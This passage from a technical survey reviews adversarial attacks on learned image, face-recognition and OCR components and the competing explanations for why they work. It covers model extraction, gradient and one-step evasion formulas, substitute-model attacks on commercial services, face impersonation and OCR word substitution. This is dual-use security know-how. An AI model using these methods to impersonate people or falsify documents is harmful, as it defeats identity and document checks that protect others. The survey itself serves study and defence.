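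The SVM, stop-sign and glasses attacks were researchers' demonstrations. They are good evidence that learned vision components have this weakness, but they don't show that anyone has profited from it. A criminal would need access to the training data or the supply of models, and would often have to wait for the victim to train and install the component, which is much harder than holding a photograph up to a camera.

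### Copying a model and recovering its data

An attacker can also use query answers to build a copy of a component, which is called model extraction. Lowd and Meek's method for recovering weights does this for a linear classifier that returns only yes or no. Copying is much easier if the classifier also returns its exact score. One query with a black image gives the threshold, and one query for each pixel gives that pixel's weight, so 1,025 queries are enough to exactly copy a classifier of 1,024-pixel images.

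A deep network has no such simple solution, but the attacker can train a substitute on its outputs. Even an imperfect substitute lets the attacker develop inputs without sending more queries, then try them on the original. Hiding a learned component's parameters therefore gives only partial protection, as does hiding a hand-crafted component's rules.

Other attacks recover information about people. An attacker can use membership inference to try to find out whether a particular person's data were in the training set, or model inversion to try to reconstruct the data. Biggio and Roli also mention hill-climbing attacks on biometric systems, which recover a user's stored face or fingerprint record. The attacker submits a picture, changes it slightly, keeps any change that raises the similarity score, and repeats.

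Hill-climbing can also work against matchers that aren't learned. Kanade's program would have been vulnerable if it had reported the distance between two lists of 16 measurements, because the attack targets the enrolled person's record. With a learned matcher, the training photographs are also secret, and even a very simple kind of learning can reveal them.

Eigenface systems, for example, store the average Ψ of their M training photographs. If the owner adds one photograph Γ and recalculates the average as Ψ′, anyone who has both versions can recover the new photograph exactly:

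Γ = (M + 1) · Ψ′ − M · Ψ

A deep network does not store an average face, and recovering a photograph from its parameters is much harder. But its parameters also depend on the training photographs, and that influence remains after the photographs are deleted.

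## Adversarial examples reach faces and text, 2013 to 2018

By 2012 researchers had described in general how to attack learned components, but most of their test cases were spam filters and network monitors. Over the next six years they turned to images and found that the changes needed to fool a neural network can be too small to see. By 2018 they had tried such attacks on face recognition and OCR, almost always in the laboratory and on models they ran themselves.

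### Following the gradient past a classifier

Lowd and Meek's evasion methods worked mainly on linear classifiers. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, extended evasion to any classifier whose score changes smoothly with its input. Write g(x) for the score, which is positive when the classifier considers the input malicious, and x⁰ for the input that the attacker would ideally send. The attacker looks for

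x* = the x that minimises g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures the size of the change and d_max is the largest change the attacker can afford. The gradient of g lists, for each feature, how fast the score would rise if that feature increased slightly. The attacker moves the features a little in the opposite direction, recalculates the gradient, and repeats until the score stops falling. Biggio and colleagues aimed for the lowest possible score because an input that only just crosses the boundary would fail if the defender moved the threshold slightly.

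To illustrate the method, they trained a linear SVM on 100 MNIST digits to tell a 3 from a 7, then altered a 3 that it had classified correctly. They limited the total change to 5,000 brightness levels, an average of about 6 out of 255 for each of the 784 pixels. The SVM classified the altered digit as a 7, although it looked very little like one.

Biggio and Roli later described this work as the first to report adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear learning algorithms, but its MNIST test used a linear classifier. *AdversariaLib* (2016), which describes a software library for such attacks, confirms this. The neural networks that Biggio and colleagues attacked in the same paper detected malicious PDF files.

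The PDF detectors were mixed components because engineers had chosen their features, which were counts of about 100 keywords in the file's structure. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can rarely remove any without breaking it. Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files and set each detector to wrongly flag 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones. Malicious files with 5 to 10 added keywords nearly always got past a linear SVM.

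The neural networks at first seemed much more secure, because their scores were almost flat over large regions and the gradient gave the attacker no direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled each malicious file towards known harmless ones, and the attack began to work on the networks too. An attacker who could not see inside the detector could still collect 100 files, have the detector label them, and train a copy on those labels. Attacks developed on the copy succeeded only slightly less often than those by an attacker who could see inside the detector.

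### Changes too small to see

The discovery that drew wide attention came from a group that was studying how to interpret neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to know what the units inside a deep network respond to. They also asked how little they had to change an image before the network gave a different answer. For an image x with m pixels, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they looked for the change r that would

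minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here ‖r‖₂ is the straight-line size of the change, and the last condition keeps every pixel between black (0) and white (1). An exact solution is usually out of reach for a deep network, so they minimised

c · |r| + L(x + r, l)

The first term penalises large changes. The second is the training loss for the wrong label, which is small once the network is confident of that label. The constant c sets the balance between them, and the researchers adjusted it until the result had the label they wanted.

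They found such a change for every image they tried. On the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, the average distortion over 64 photographs was 0.0065, or less than 2 brightness levels out of 255. They published photographs of different subjects that the network classified correctly, each beside an almost identical copy that it labelled "ostrich".

On MNIST, two small networks with test errors of about 1.6 per cent got every training digit wrong after average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065. For a whole digit, that is a straight-line distance of 1.6 to 1.8, well below the 2.83 that separates the closest pair of different digits. Random noise was far less effective. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise about sixteen times as strong as these distortions, people could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got 51 per cent right.

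These results contradicted engineers' general assumption that a network which recognises new photographs well would also reliably recognise slightly altered copies of a photograph it already recognises. Szegedy and colleagues admitted that they did not know how common such adversarial images were.

Depth did not cause the weakness. A linear classifier, with no layers between the pixels and the scores, failed on every training digit after an average distortion of 0.062, about the same as the networks. A version that the researchers had restricted to very small weights withstood distortions of up to 0.14 on average, but it misread 20 per cent of ordinary test digits.

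### The fast gradient sign method

Szegedy's search took many steps for each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with one calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(F(x, θ), y))

The original image is x, the altered one is x′, and y is the correct label. As in training, F(x, θ) stands for the scores the network computes with parameters θ, and L is the loss. ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 for brighter and −1 for darker. The perturbation budget, ε, is the amount by which every pixel changes.

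If the gradient is 0.8 at one pixel and −0.02 at another, and ε is 0.25, the method brightens the first pixel by 0.25 and darkens the second by 0.25, even though the second affects the loss much less. The limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing any pixel by less than 0.25 gains the attacker nothing. Unlike training, which changes the parameters to lower the loss, the attack changes the pixels to raise it.

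Goodfellow and colleagues reported these error rates:

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (softmax) classifier | MNIST digits | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, a type of deep network | MNIST digits | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, small colour pictures in ten classes | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The networks therefore usually gave wrong answers with high confidence. The linear classifier did worst, which is further evidence that the problem is not limited to deep networks.

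A budget of 0.25 is easy to see because it shifts every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or paper, so a person can still read the digits easily. Their example for a large photograph used ε = 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can store. The claim that the changes are invisible is therefore based on photographs, while the highest error rates in the table come from digits with visible shading. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that the one-step method caused errors on 63 to 69 per cent of ImageNet photographs for budgets from 2 to 32, on a scale where white is 255.

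One step can miss, because the gradient changes as the image changes. Kurakin and colleagues therefore repeated it in smaller steps. In the notation used above, their iterated version, which the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) sets out, is

x₀ = x, and xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓL(F(xₙ, θ), y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, Clip pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or left the valid range. To produce a gross mistake, the attacker can also choose the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability and take steps that lower the loss for that label.

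The fast method also made it practical to defend a network by generating new adversarial examples throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues did this, giving the adversarial examples the same weight as ordinary digits, and the maxout network's error on attacked digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86 to 90 per cent, and twelve networks voting together still had an error of 91.1 per cent. These figures cover only the one-step method, and the retrained network's average confidence when it was wrong was still 81.4 per cent.

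### Transfer and substitute models

All of these calculations require the model's parameters, which a company can keep secret. Szegedy and colleagues found that secrecy might not help much. They split the 60,000 MNIST training digits in half and trained a network on each half. Adversarial examples made for the first network fooled the second 5.9 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent for random noise of about the same strength. When they increased the distortion from about 0.06 to 0.1, the rate rose to 43 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for noise of that strength.

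They called it most surprising that the effect carried over between networks trained on different examples. But transfer was weak at the smallest distortions, so an attacker who relies on it has to make larger changes. Goodfellow and colleagues later found that different models often make the same mistake. When their maxout network and the linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time.

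Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used transfer to attack models that they could only query. Their attacker sees only the label that the target gives each image, not a score, and has no large training set. The attacker starts with a small set of images, such as ten of each digit, and trains a substitute model on the target's labels for them. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradient to alter the images in ways chosen to reveal the most about the target's decision boundaries. The target labels the altered images, and the attacker retrains the substitute on the larger set.

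Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds. The attacker then applies the fast gradient sign method or a similar one to the substitute to make adversarial images, and submits them to the target. The substitute does not have to be accurate or have the same layers as the target, as long as its decision boundaries lie in roughly the same places.

Papernot and colleagues tried this on models hosted by three commercial services. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24 per cent of the altered images, Amazon's 96.19 per cent and Google's 88.94 per cent. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that the Google figure came from 800 queries and a perturbation budget of 0.3, and that a refined method using 2,000 queries raised it to 97.72 per cent.

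These numbers come from attacks on the researchers' own classifiers, which Amazon's and Google's services had trained automatically on MNIST digits the researchers uploaded. They never attacked a model that another customer relied on, and they informed the companies. They counted any wrong digit as a success, whereas a forger would usually need a particular one. Even so, they succeeded without knowing what kind of model the services had trained.

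### Altered photographs against a face matcher

The methods described so far raise the loss for a class, such as the digit 3. Most face matchers compare lists of numbers instead, so an attacker has to produce a list close to the victim's.

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, did this with VGG Face, a publicly available network trained on photographs of 2,622 people. They averaged the network's lists for up to 50 photographs of each person to make that person's stored template. LOTS, which stands for layerwise origin-target synthesis, then alters an attacker's photograph x to reduce

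½ · ‖t − f(x)‖²

where f(x) is the list for the attacker's photograph and t is the victim's template. Each step changes no pixel by more than about one brightness level out of 255. The program stops when the two lists are close enough for a match, or gives up after 500 steps, by which point the changes would be easy to see.

The attack was white-box, with full knowledge of the network and the templates. Rozsa and colleagues took one photograph of each of 12 celebrities, six of whom were among the 2,622 people, and tried to alter it so that the system would recognise it as each of the other people in turn, making more than 31,000 attempts on each system. When the network named the person directly, about 98.3 to 98.4 per cent of the attempts succeeded. When the system compared lists, all of them succeeded. The failures mostly involved the same 41 to 45 targets, whom the researchers suspected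 the network had trouble recognising even without an attack.

The matchers were set to accept one stranger in a thousand, so a small alteration to the file raised an impostor's chance of being accepted from 0.1 per cent to certainty. Of the two ways of comparing lists, the one that was more accurate on ordinary photographs could be fooled with slightly smaller changes, so choosing a matcher by its test score meant choosing the one that was easier to attack.

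One in a thousand is a loose setting for a security system. Rozsa and colleagues expected the method to work at stricter settings too, but were not sure the changes would stay hard to notice. More importantly, they worked only with image files. A criminal could upload such a file to a website that accepts photographs, but could not use it at a door or border gate, where the camera takes the picture.

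### Through a camera

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples survive being printed and photographed. They printed clean and altered pictures on an office printer, photographed them with a phone under ordinary indoor light, and gave the cropped photographs to an ImageNet classifier. To measure average performance, they used 102 randomly chosen pictures for each attack method and each limit on the size of the alteration.

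Some of the printed pictures still fooled the classifier. According to *Adversarial Examples*, those made in one step held up well when photographed, but those made by iterated methods, which depend on finer adjustments, did not. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, cautioned that the prints seemed to work only directly in front of the camera, with little variation in distance, angle and light.

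*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with budgets of 2 to 16 levels out of 255. Printing destroyed the changes made by both the one-step method and an iterated one, and the classifier recognised the photographed prints correctly. When the attack instead calculated the loss from the classifier's answers to such photographs, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. Both experiments indicate that an attacker has to plan for the camera. The one-step method did worse here than in the earlier experiment, possibly because the printers, cameras and classifiers differed.

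*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) presents spectacle frames whose printed colours cause a face recognition network to misidentify the wearer. The attacker knows the network but, as *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018) explains, can change only physical objects in front of the camera. The calculation can therefore alter only the pixels that the frames cover. Those changes can be large and colourful, because a bystander sees odd glasses and has no reason to suspect an attack.

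The wearer may want to pass as a particular person (impersonation) or only to avoid being recognised (dodging). In *Adversarial Generative Nets*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) reported improved glasses for both purposes. Such glasses work on a network that nobody has tampered with, unlike glasses that trigger a backdoor.

The demonstrations show that a worn object can defeat a learned face recogniser through a real camera. They are weaker evidence about how often a stranger could get past a working door lock, because the researchers knew which network they were attacking and could try designs on it beforehand. *FACESEC* (2021), a framework for testing face recognition systems, examined five systems and found that knowing the network's design helped an attacker without access to the system much more than knowing its training data did.

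Light can also replace the printed pattern. *Invisible Mask* (2018) describes a small device that shines infrared light, which cameras can detect but bystanders cannot see, onto the wearer's face. In a study on a large set of photographs, the method found a pattern the device could produce in more than 70 per cent of cases. That figure measures how often a suitable pattern existed, not how often someone gained entry. Other researchers put stickers on road signs to make networks misread them.

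### Changing words in a document

In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) made an OCR program misread text as words they had chosen in advance, whereas image spammers had only wanted such programs to miss their words. They attacked the learned recogniser in an early release of Tesseract 4. Because Tesseract is open source, they had complete access to the recogniser's parameters and to every other step of the program.

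Tesseract 4 reads a whole line at a time, and this makes the attack harder than fooling a digit classifier. Every character of the output has to be right, and a change that turns "in" into "ex" in one word may fail in another, because the network's reading of each letter depends on its neighbours. Song and Shmatikov found that pasting altered pictures of single letters into a line did not work. Instead they altered the line as a whole, choosing the image x′ that would

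minimise c · L(F(x′, θ), t′) + ‖x − x′‖²

where t′ is the text they wanted Tesseract to output. This has nearly the same form as the problem that Szegedy and colleagues solved. The difference lies in the loss, which adds up the probabilities of all the ways to fit the text to the slices of the image. For example, the slice-by-slice reading "c, a, a, blank, t, t" counts as "cat".

"Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images" (2018) tested an attack on Tesseract, a text-recognition program, using 120 pairs of words with opposite meanings and similar spellings, such as "presence" and "absence". The words were rendered as images in 16 fonts, and a small fraction of the pixels was changed to make Tesseract read the opposite word. This worked for 79 to 97 per cent of the images, depending on the font, and for over 90 per cent in most fonts. Tesseract had read nearly all of the unaltered images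 correctly, and the altered words were still easy for a person to read.

Changing one or two words can be enough to change a document's meaning. Song and Shmatikov altered the image of an e-mail from Hillary Clinton's published correspondence so that Tesseract read a dinner invitation for Tuesday 19 May as one for Thursday 21 May. In another e-mail, about troops in Afghanistan, changing "increase" to "decrease" in two places made the United States appear to be reducing its forces. Words on their list occurred in 2,207 of the 7,945 e-mails.

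The errors also caused mistakes in programs that use the text. Song and Shmatikov chose 250 film reviews from each of two collections, all with a sentiment they already knew how to reverse by changing words, and made altered images of them. A classifier had correctly judged whether each original review was favourable. When it was given the OCR output from the altered images, it was right about 5 per cent of the reviews in one collection and none in the other. No person reads the OCR output in such a system, so even an ungrammatical substitution can go unnoticed.

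Printing and scanning the text protected against the attack more than the OCR software did. Changes large enough to survive the process usually made Tesseract reject the image as too noisy. Song and Shmatikov showed one altered word that still fooled Tesseract after being printed and scanned, which proves that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds. They also listed transfer to other OCR programs as a limitation.

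Later work found that an even smaller change could be enough. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) used purely black-and-white images, where an attacker can only flip a pixel, not shade it faintly. The test used 100 four-letter English words that Tesseract 4.1.1 had read correctly. For about half of them, flipping one pixel made the program output a different dictionary word. This is the smallest possible change when measured by the number of pixels, but it is as large as the cut through the apex of the A when measured by the largest change to any one pixel.

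### Researchers as the first attackers

Researchers found these weaknesses, and few of the systems they attacked protected anything. Szegedy and colleagues attacked some of the most accurate networks of their day because the errors were scientifically puzzling. This fits the view that adversarial examples attracted attention once ordinary errors had become rare. The PDF experiments are closer to the incentive account, because criminals did hide malicious code in PDFs, but there too the researchers attacked detectors they had built themselves.

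A thief would also compare these methods with cheaper ones. An ordinary photograph of the owner had been enough to unlock the laptops of 2009. Printed spectacles make more sense for someone who wants the system to mistake them for another person while a guard is watching. An altered invoice could work where nobody compares the OCR output with the page. The experiments show that such attacks are technically possible, but none recorded a criminal using one or measured its cost.

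These success rates were measured on models from 2013 to 2018. VGG Face predates the matchers that lead NIST's tests in 2026, and vision-language models read documents differently from Tesseract 4, so a rate of 98 or 90 per cent cannot be assumed to hold for either. Research on the underlying weakness continues. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) treats it as a mathematical property of convolutional networks in general, a broader claim than the early experiments could support, but gives no failure rate for any face matcher or document reader now in use.

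## Explanations of why learned functions break, 2014 to 2026

By 2014 researchers could make a network misread almost any image, but they disagreed about the cause. If the cause lies in images, or in every function that takes thousands of numbers as input, then hand-crafted components have the same weakness. If it lies in fitting a function to examples, then learned components have the weakness and mixed ones have it in part.

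### Small changes that add up

Early explanations blamed the complicated, strongly nonlinear functions that deep networks compute. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the networks are too linear. In a linear classifier that gives each pixel a weight wᵢ, a change of δᵢ to each pixel moves the score by

Σᵢ wᵢ · δᵢ

Take an image of 10,000 pixels, weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and a change of 1/255 per pixel, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. If the attacker gives every change the same sign as its weight, all the terms are positive and the score moves by

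10,000 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.39

If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel, and the typical movement is only

√10,000 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.004

Both changes are invisible, but the aligned one moves a score that is 0.3 above the threshold to below it, while the random one hardly moves the score. The shift from an aligned change grows in proportion to the number of pixels, and the shift from a random change grows only with the square root of that number. The attacker's advantage over noise is therefore 100-fold for the 10,000 pixels here and would be 1,000-fold for a million.

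Designers build deep networks from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges because such networks are easier to train, although the networks as a whole are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method attacks a network as if it were linear, and they took its success as evidence that this linear behaviour makes networks vulnerable. For a truly linear classifier, the method finds the most damaging change exactly. They trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6 per cent to 99 per cent when the method changed each pixel by 0.25. The added pattern had no recognisable connection with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

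A hand-made template is just as linear. Suppose an engineer draws an A and an H in black and white, and the program picks whichever drawing is closer to the scan. The attacker's best change lightens the pixels that are black only in the A and darkens those that are black only in the H. On a clean scan of the A, all of these pixels have to reach the grey halfway between black and white before the program changes its answer. By then a person would see a grey A and a grey H on top of each other.

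Extra pixels do not help this attacker, because each pixel that adds to the attack also added to the A's original lead. A learned classifier can put weight on pixels where the two classes hardly differ, and changing those pixels moves the score by more than they added to the lead. This arithmetic is for an ideal case, not an experiment, and a worn or slanted A would start with a smaller lead. Still, it suggests that linearity explains how small changes add up, but not why a learned classifier's weights produce a lead small enough for those changes to overcome.

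In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) also object that some adversarial examples lie where the network clearly does not behave linearly, and that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported an exception, networks of radial basis functions, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored point. Goodfellow and colleagues also saw a conflict between designing a model that is easy to train and one that resists attack.

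Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin disputed the linear account in 2016. They proposed that a classifier's boundary can separate the training images correctly but be tilted, so that it passes very close to them in directions in which real images never vary. On this view, the classifier is vulnerable because it has overfitted, or adapted to accidents of its training set, and better training could remove the vulnerability.

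### Errors close to every image

Other researchers looked for the cause in the number of dimensions alone. In 2018 and 2019, groups led by Justin Gilmer and Ali Shafahi argued that for certain kinds of data, any decision boundary must pass close to a large share of the inputs.

A standard result about bell curves shows how this can happen. Suppose each input is a list of 10,000 numbers, drawn independently from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A typical input is then a distance of about 100 from the centre. If a component is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, at least half of all inputs are within 2.33 of an error, however the errors are arranged. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only raises that distance to 4.75.

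This calculation is the same for hand-crafted and learned components. If a hole counter gets 1 per cent of such inputs wrong, those inputs are as close to the rest as they would be for a learned component with the same error rate. If the argument applied to real images, it would therefore remove the distinction between the two kinds of component. Anderson, in *New Directions?*, accepts a general version of the argument and writes that many dimensions make blind spots "mathematically inevitable".

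That claim goes further than the theorems, which cover only certain distributions. Photographs differ from lists of independent random numbers because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. Ilyas and colleagues add that researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image collections, which would be impossible if geometry alone ruled out robustness at the perturbation sizes they tested. The theorems may still set a limit that no classifier has reached yet.

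One explanation that does concern learning is that a robust classifier needs more training data than an accurate one. In a theoretical model by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows with √d, where d is the number of inputs. Going from pictures of 32 by 32 pixels to 320 by 320 multiplies d by 100 and the number of examples by ten. A purely hand-written rule needs no examples, because an engineer writes it from what they already know. A mixed component may need fewer than a deep network, because its classifier receives a few counts instead of thousands of pixels, but this helps only if the attacker cannot easily change the counts.

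### Accuracy from many weak clues

A group led by Dimitris Tsipras argued that robustness and accuracy can conflict even with unlimited data. Suppose, for example, that a component has one strong clue and 10,000 weak clues for choosing between two classes. The strong clue is right 95 per cent of the time, and a small change to the image cannot reverse it. Each weak clue is a number that averages 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so on its own it is right only 51.2 per cent of the time.

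The sum of the weak clues averages 300 for the first class, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 99.87 per cent of the time. Training for accuracy will favour the sum over the strong clue. An attacker who shifts each weak clue by 0.06, a small fraction of its normal variation, changes the average from 300 to −300, and the component is then right 0.13 per cent of the time. A component that relied on the strong clue alone would score 95 per cent with or without the attack.

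This explanation separates learned components from hand-crafted ones better than linearity or geometry does. No engineer could find 10,000 rules that are each right 51.2 per cent of the time by looking at pictures, or would write them all out. An engineer would use only the strong clue, and the component would be less accurate. Components that are partly hand-crafted and partly learned fall between the two. For the Viola–Jones face detector, for example, engineers decided that the clues had to be rectangles, and a learning procedure selected the thousands of rectangle features that the detector adds up.

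Robustness does not always conflict with accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on altered digits reduced the error on ordinary digits from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent, and a larger network trained this way averaged 0.78 per cent. Ilyas and colleagues also describe an artificial problem in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier instead, only because it does not reward robustness.

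### Features that are predictive but fragile

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain clues of this kind. They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

the average of y · f(x) is at least ρ, for some ρ > 0

and robust if it stays useful after the worst allowed change δ to each image:

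the average of min over δ of y · f(x + δ) is at least γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is "non-robust", or fragile. The definition also covers hand-crafted features. For example, the number of holes in a letter helps tell an A from an H, but this feature is fragile if the attacker may turn a few pixels from black to white. If the attacker may only add faint shading, it is robust on a clean page, because the reader first converts the scan to pure black and white, which removes the shading.

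The researchers then built two kinds of altered training set from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. For the first, they used a fairly robust network. For each training picture, they chose another picture at random and adjusted it until the network's last internal layer gave nearly the same numbers as for the training picture. They gave the adjusted picture the training picture's label. It contained the features that the robust network used, while any other features came from the random picture and had no connection with the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network.

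They trained new networks on these sets without any defence and tested them on the original test pictures. The attack budgets of 0.25 and 0.5 are straight-line distances. A distance of 0.5, spread evenly over a picture, changes each pixel value by about 2 brightness levels out of 255.

| Training | Correct without attack | Correct at budget 0.25 | Correct at budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
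| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Training on attacked pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

When only the training pictures were changed, ordinary training produced a much more robust network, so part of the weakness comes from what those pictures contain.

The second kind of set looked mislabelled. The researchers slightly altered each picture so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. A dog picture with an invisible change might be labelled "cat". A person would learn nothing useful from such a set, but a new network trained on it correctly classified 63.3 per cent of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures, where guessing would give 10 per cent. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds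 and insects, the figure was 87.9 per cent.

Those results used random wrong labels. A stricter version gave each class one fixed wrong label, for example labelling every dog a cat. The visible features then consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the new networks still classified 43.7 and 64.4 per cent of the ordinary test pictures correctly. What they had learned from the invisible changes also applied to real pictures, which is hard to explain if adversarial changes merely exploit accidents of one network.

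Fragile features would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since two networks trained on similar pictures would learn the same ones. The researchers trained five network designs on the mislabelled set. Attacks made on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from this set.

Critics showed that this account is incomplete. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new network cannot learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of parameters. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes exist, but reply that useful but fragile features are enough to keep networks vulnerable unless training discourages their use.

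Gabriel Goh objected that some visible information might leak into the set with random wrong labels, but he measured the leak and found it could explain only a small amount of accuracy. In the version with fixed wrong labels, any leak would lower the score. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) disputes the sharp division between the two kinds of feature and argues that many fragile patterns are entangled with ones people recognise. Oscar Deniz, a researcher quoted by Communications of the ACM, blames "the current forms of machine learning" rather than the data.

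Both sides can be partly right. The fragile patterns are in the photographs regardless of training, but they cause harm only when a component uses them. Ordinary training picks up any pattern that lowers the loss, while engineers can use only patterns they have noticed, and they are unlikely to notice invisible ones. So this explanation applies specifically to learned components, but only for attacks that rely on changes people cannot see. It gives no reason to expect a hand-crafted reader to still recognize an A after a visible change, such as a cut through its apex.

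### Texture, shortcuts and the directions that matter

Networks rely on some visible patterns that their builders did not intend them to use. Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet depend heavily on texture, such as fur, where people would use shape. Networks trained on a version of ImageNet without its usual textures were more robust to some kinds of accidental image damage.

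Relying on texture is one case of shortcut learning, in which a network learns a rule that works on the training and test pictures but fails elsewhere. If all of one employee's training photographs had the same blue background, a face matcher could learn to identify that employee by the background and still pass a test on photographs from the same session.

Hand-crafted features can describe texture too, as local binary patterns did in earlier face recognition, so texture alone does not separate them from learned components. But the engineers who chose those patterns knew what they measured, whereas the builders of a network have to discover its shortcuts by experiment. Accidental damage is also a milder test than an attacker who searches for the worst change.

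*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) examined how a network's accuracy is connected to its vulnerability to attack. The paper treated each image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value and looked for the directions that change the class scores most. One such direction is a faint pattern of scratches, and adding enough of it to a picture of a bird makes the network classify the bird as a frog. The scores respond to the pattern in much the same way whatever else is in the picture.

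Jetley and colleagues then kept only the image components along the most sensitive directions. The networks often classified these reduced images about as well as the originals. When the researchers kept only the components along the least sensitive directions, accuracy collapsed. Existing attacks made most of their changes along the sensitive directions, the same ones needed for accurate classification.

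If so, a defender cannot simply filter out the dangerous directions. Jetley and colleagues tried this by shrinking images from 227 to 200 pixels a side and enlarging them again before AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest, classified them. Accuracy fell from 57.75 to 55.80 per cent, and the share of attacked images on which the network changed its answer fell from 100 to 32.75 per cent. When they made the attack's changes to the images ten times stronger, that share rose to 97.65 per cent, although the changes were still only about 2 per cent of the size of the images. Shrinking to 100 pixels lowered accuracy by almost ten percentage points, and the stronger attack still succeeded on 88.3 per cent of images.

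Every classifier must be sensitive to some changes in its input, or it would give every input the same answer. A classifier that reads letters by their strokes is sensitive to adding or removing a crossbar, which a person also sees as a change of letter. Jetley and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, judged against human vision, only if it uses the same features. Engineers' features crudely approximate those of human vision, but the learned patterns that Jetley and colleagues found have no visible link to their classes.

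### Features in overlapping directions

Another explanation is that networks are easy to attack because of how they store information. Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed this in 2022 and showed in toy networks how an attack could work. Two groups developed the idea further in 2025. A layer of a network holds a list of numbers, and a feature, such as the presence of fur, corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. If the list has n numbers, at most n directions can all be at right angles to each other. A network that needs more than n features has to let their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

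Write aᵢ for how strongly feature i is present and vᵢ for its direction, with length 1. When a later layer reads off feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ · (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all the other features i

The second part, interference, stays small on ordinary images because few features are present at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 200 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1 to the reading for "cat", as if a cat were fully present. The small contributions add up because of linearity, again, and the overlaps determine which combinations of features are dangerous.

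*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended the earlier experiments, using toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then recover them. Apart from one dip, the networks became easier to attack as they packed in more features. Training them on attacked inputs made them pack in fewer, so packing and vulnerability each affected the other.

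Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps between a network's features to derive the most damaging change to an input, then compared it with the changes that an iterated attack found. The derived and found changes had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When a network had as many internal dimensions as classes, it could represent the classes without overlap, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

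The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. In artificial data where features occurred independently, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When the features occurred together in a fixed pattern, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98 per cent transferred.

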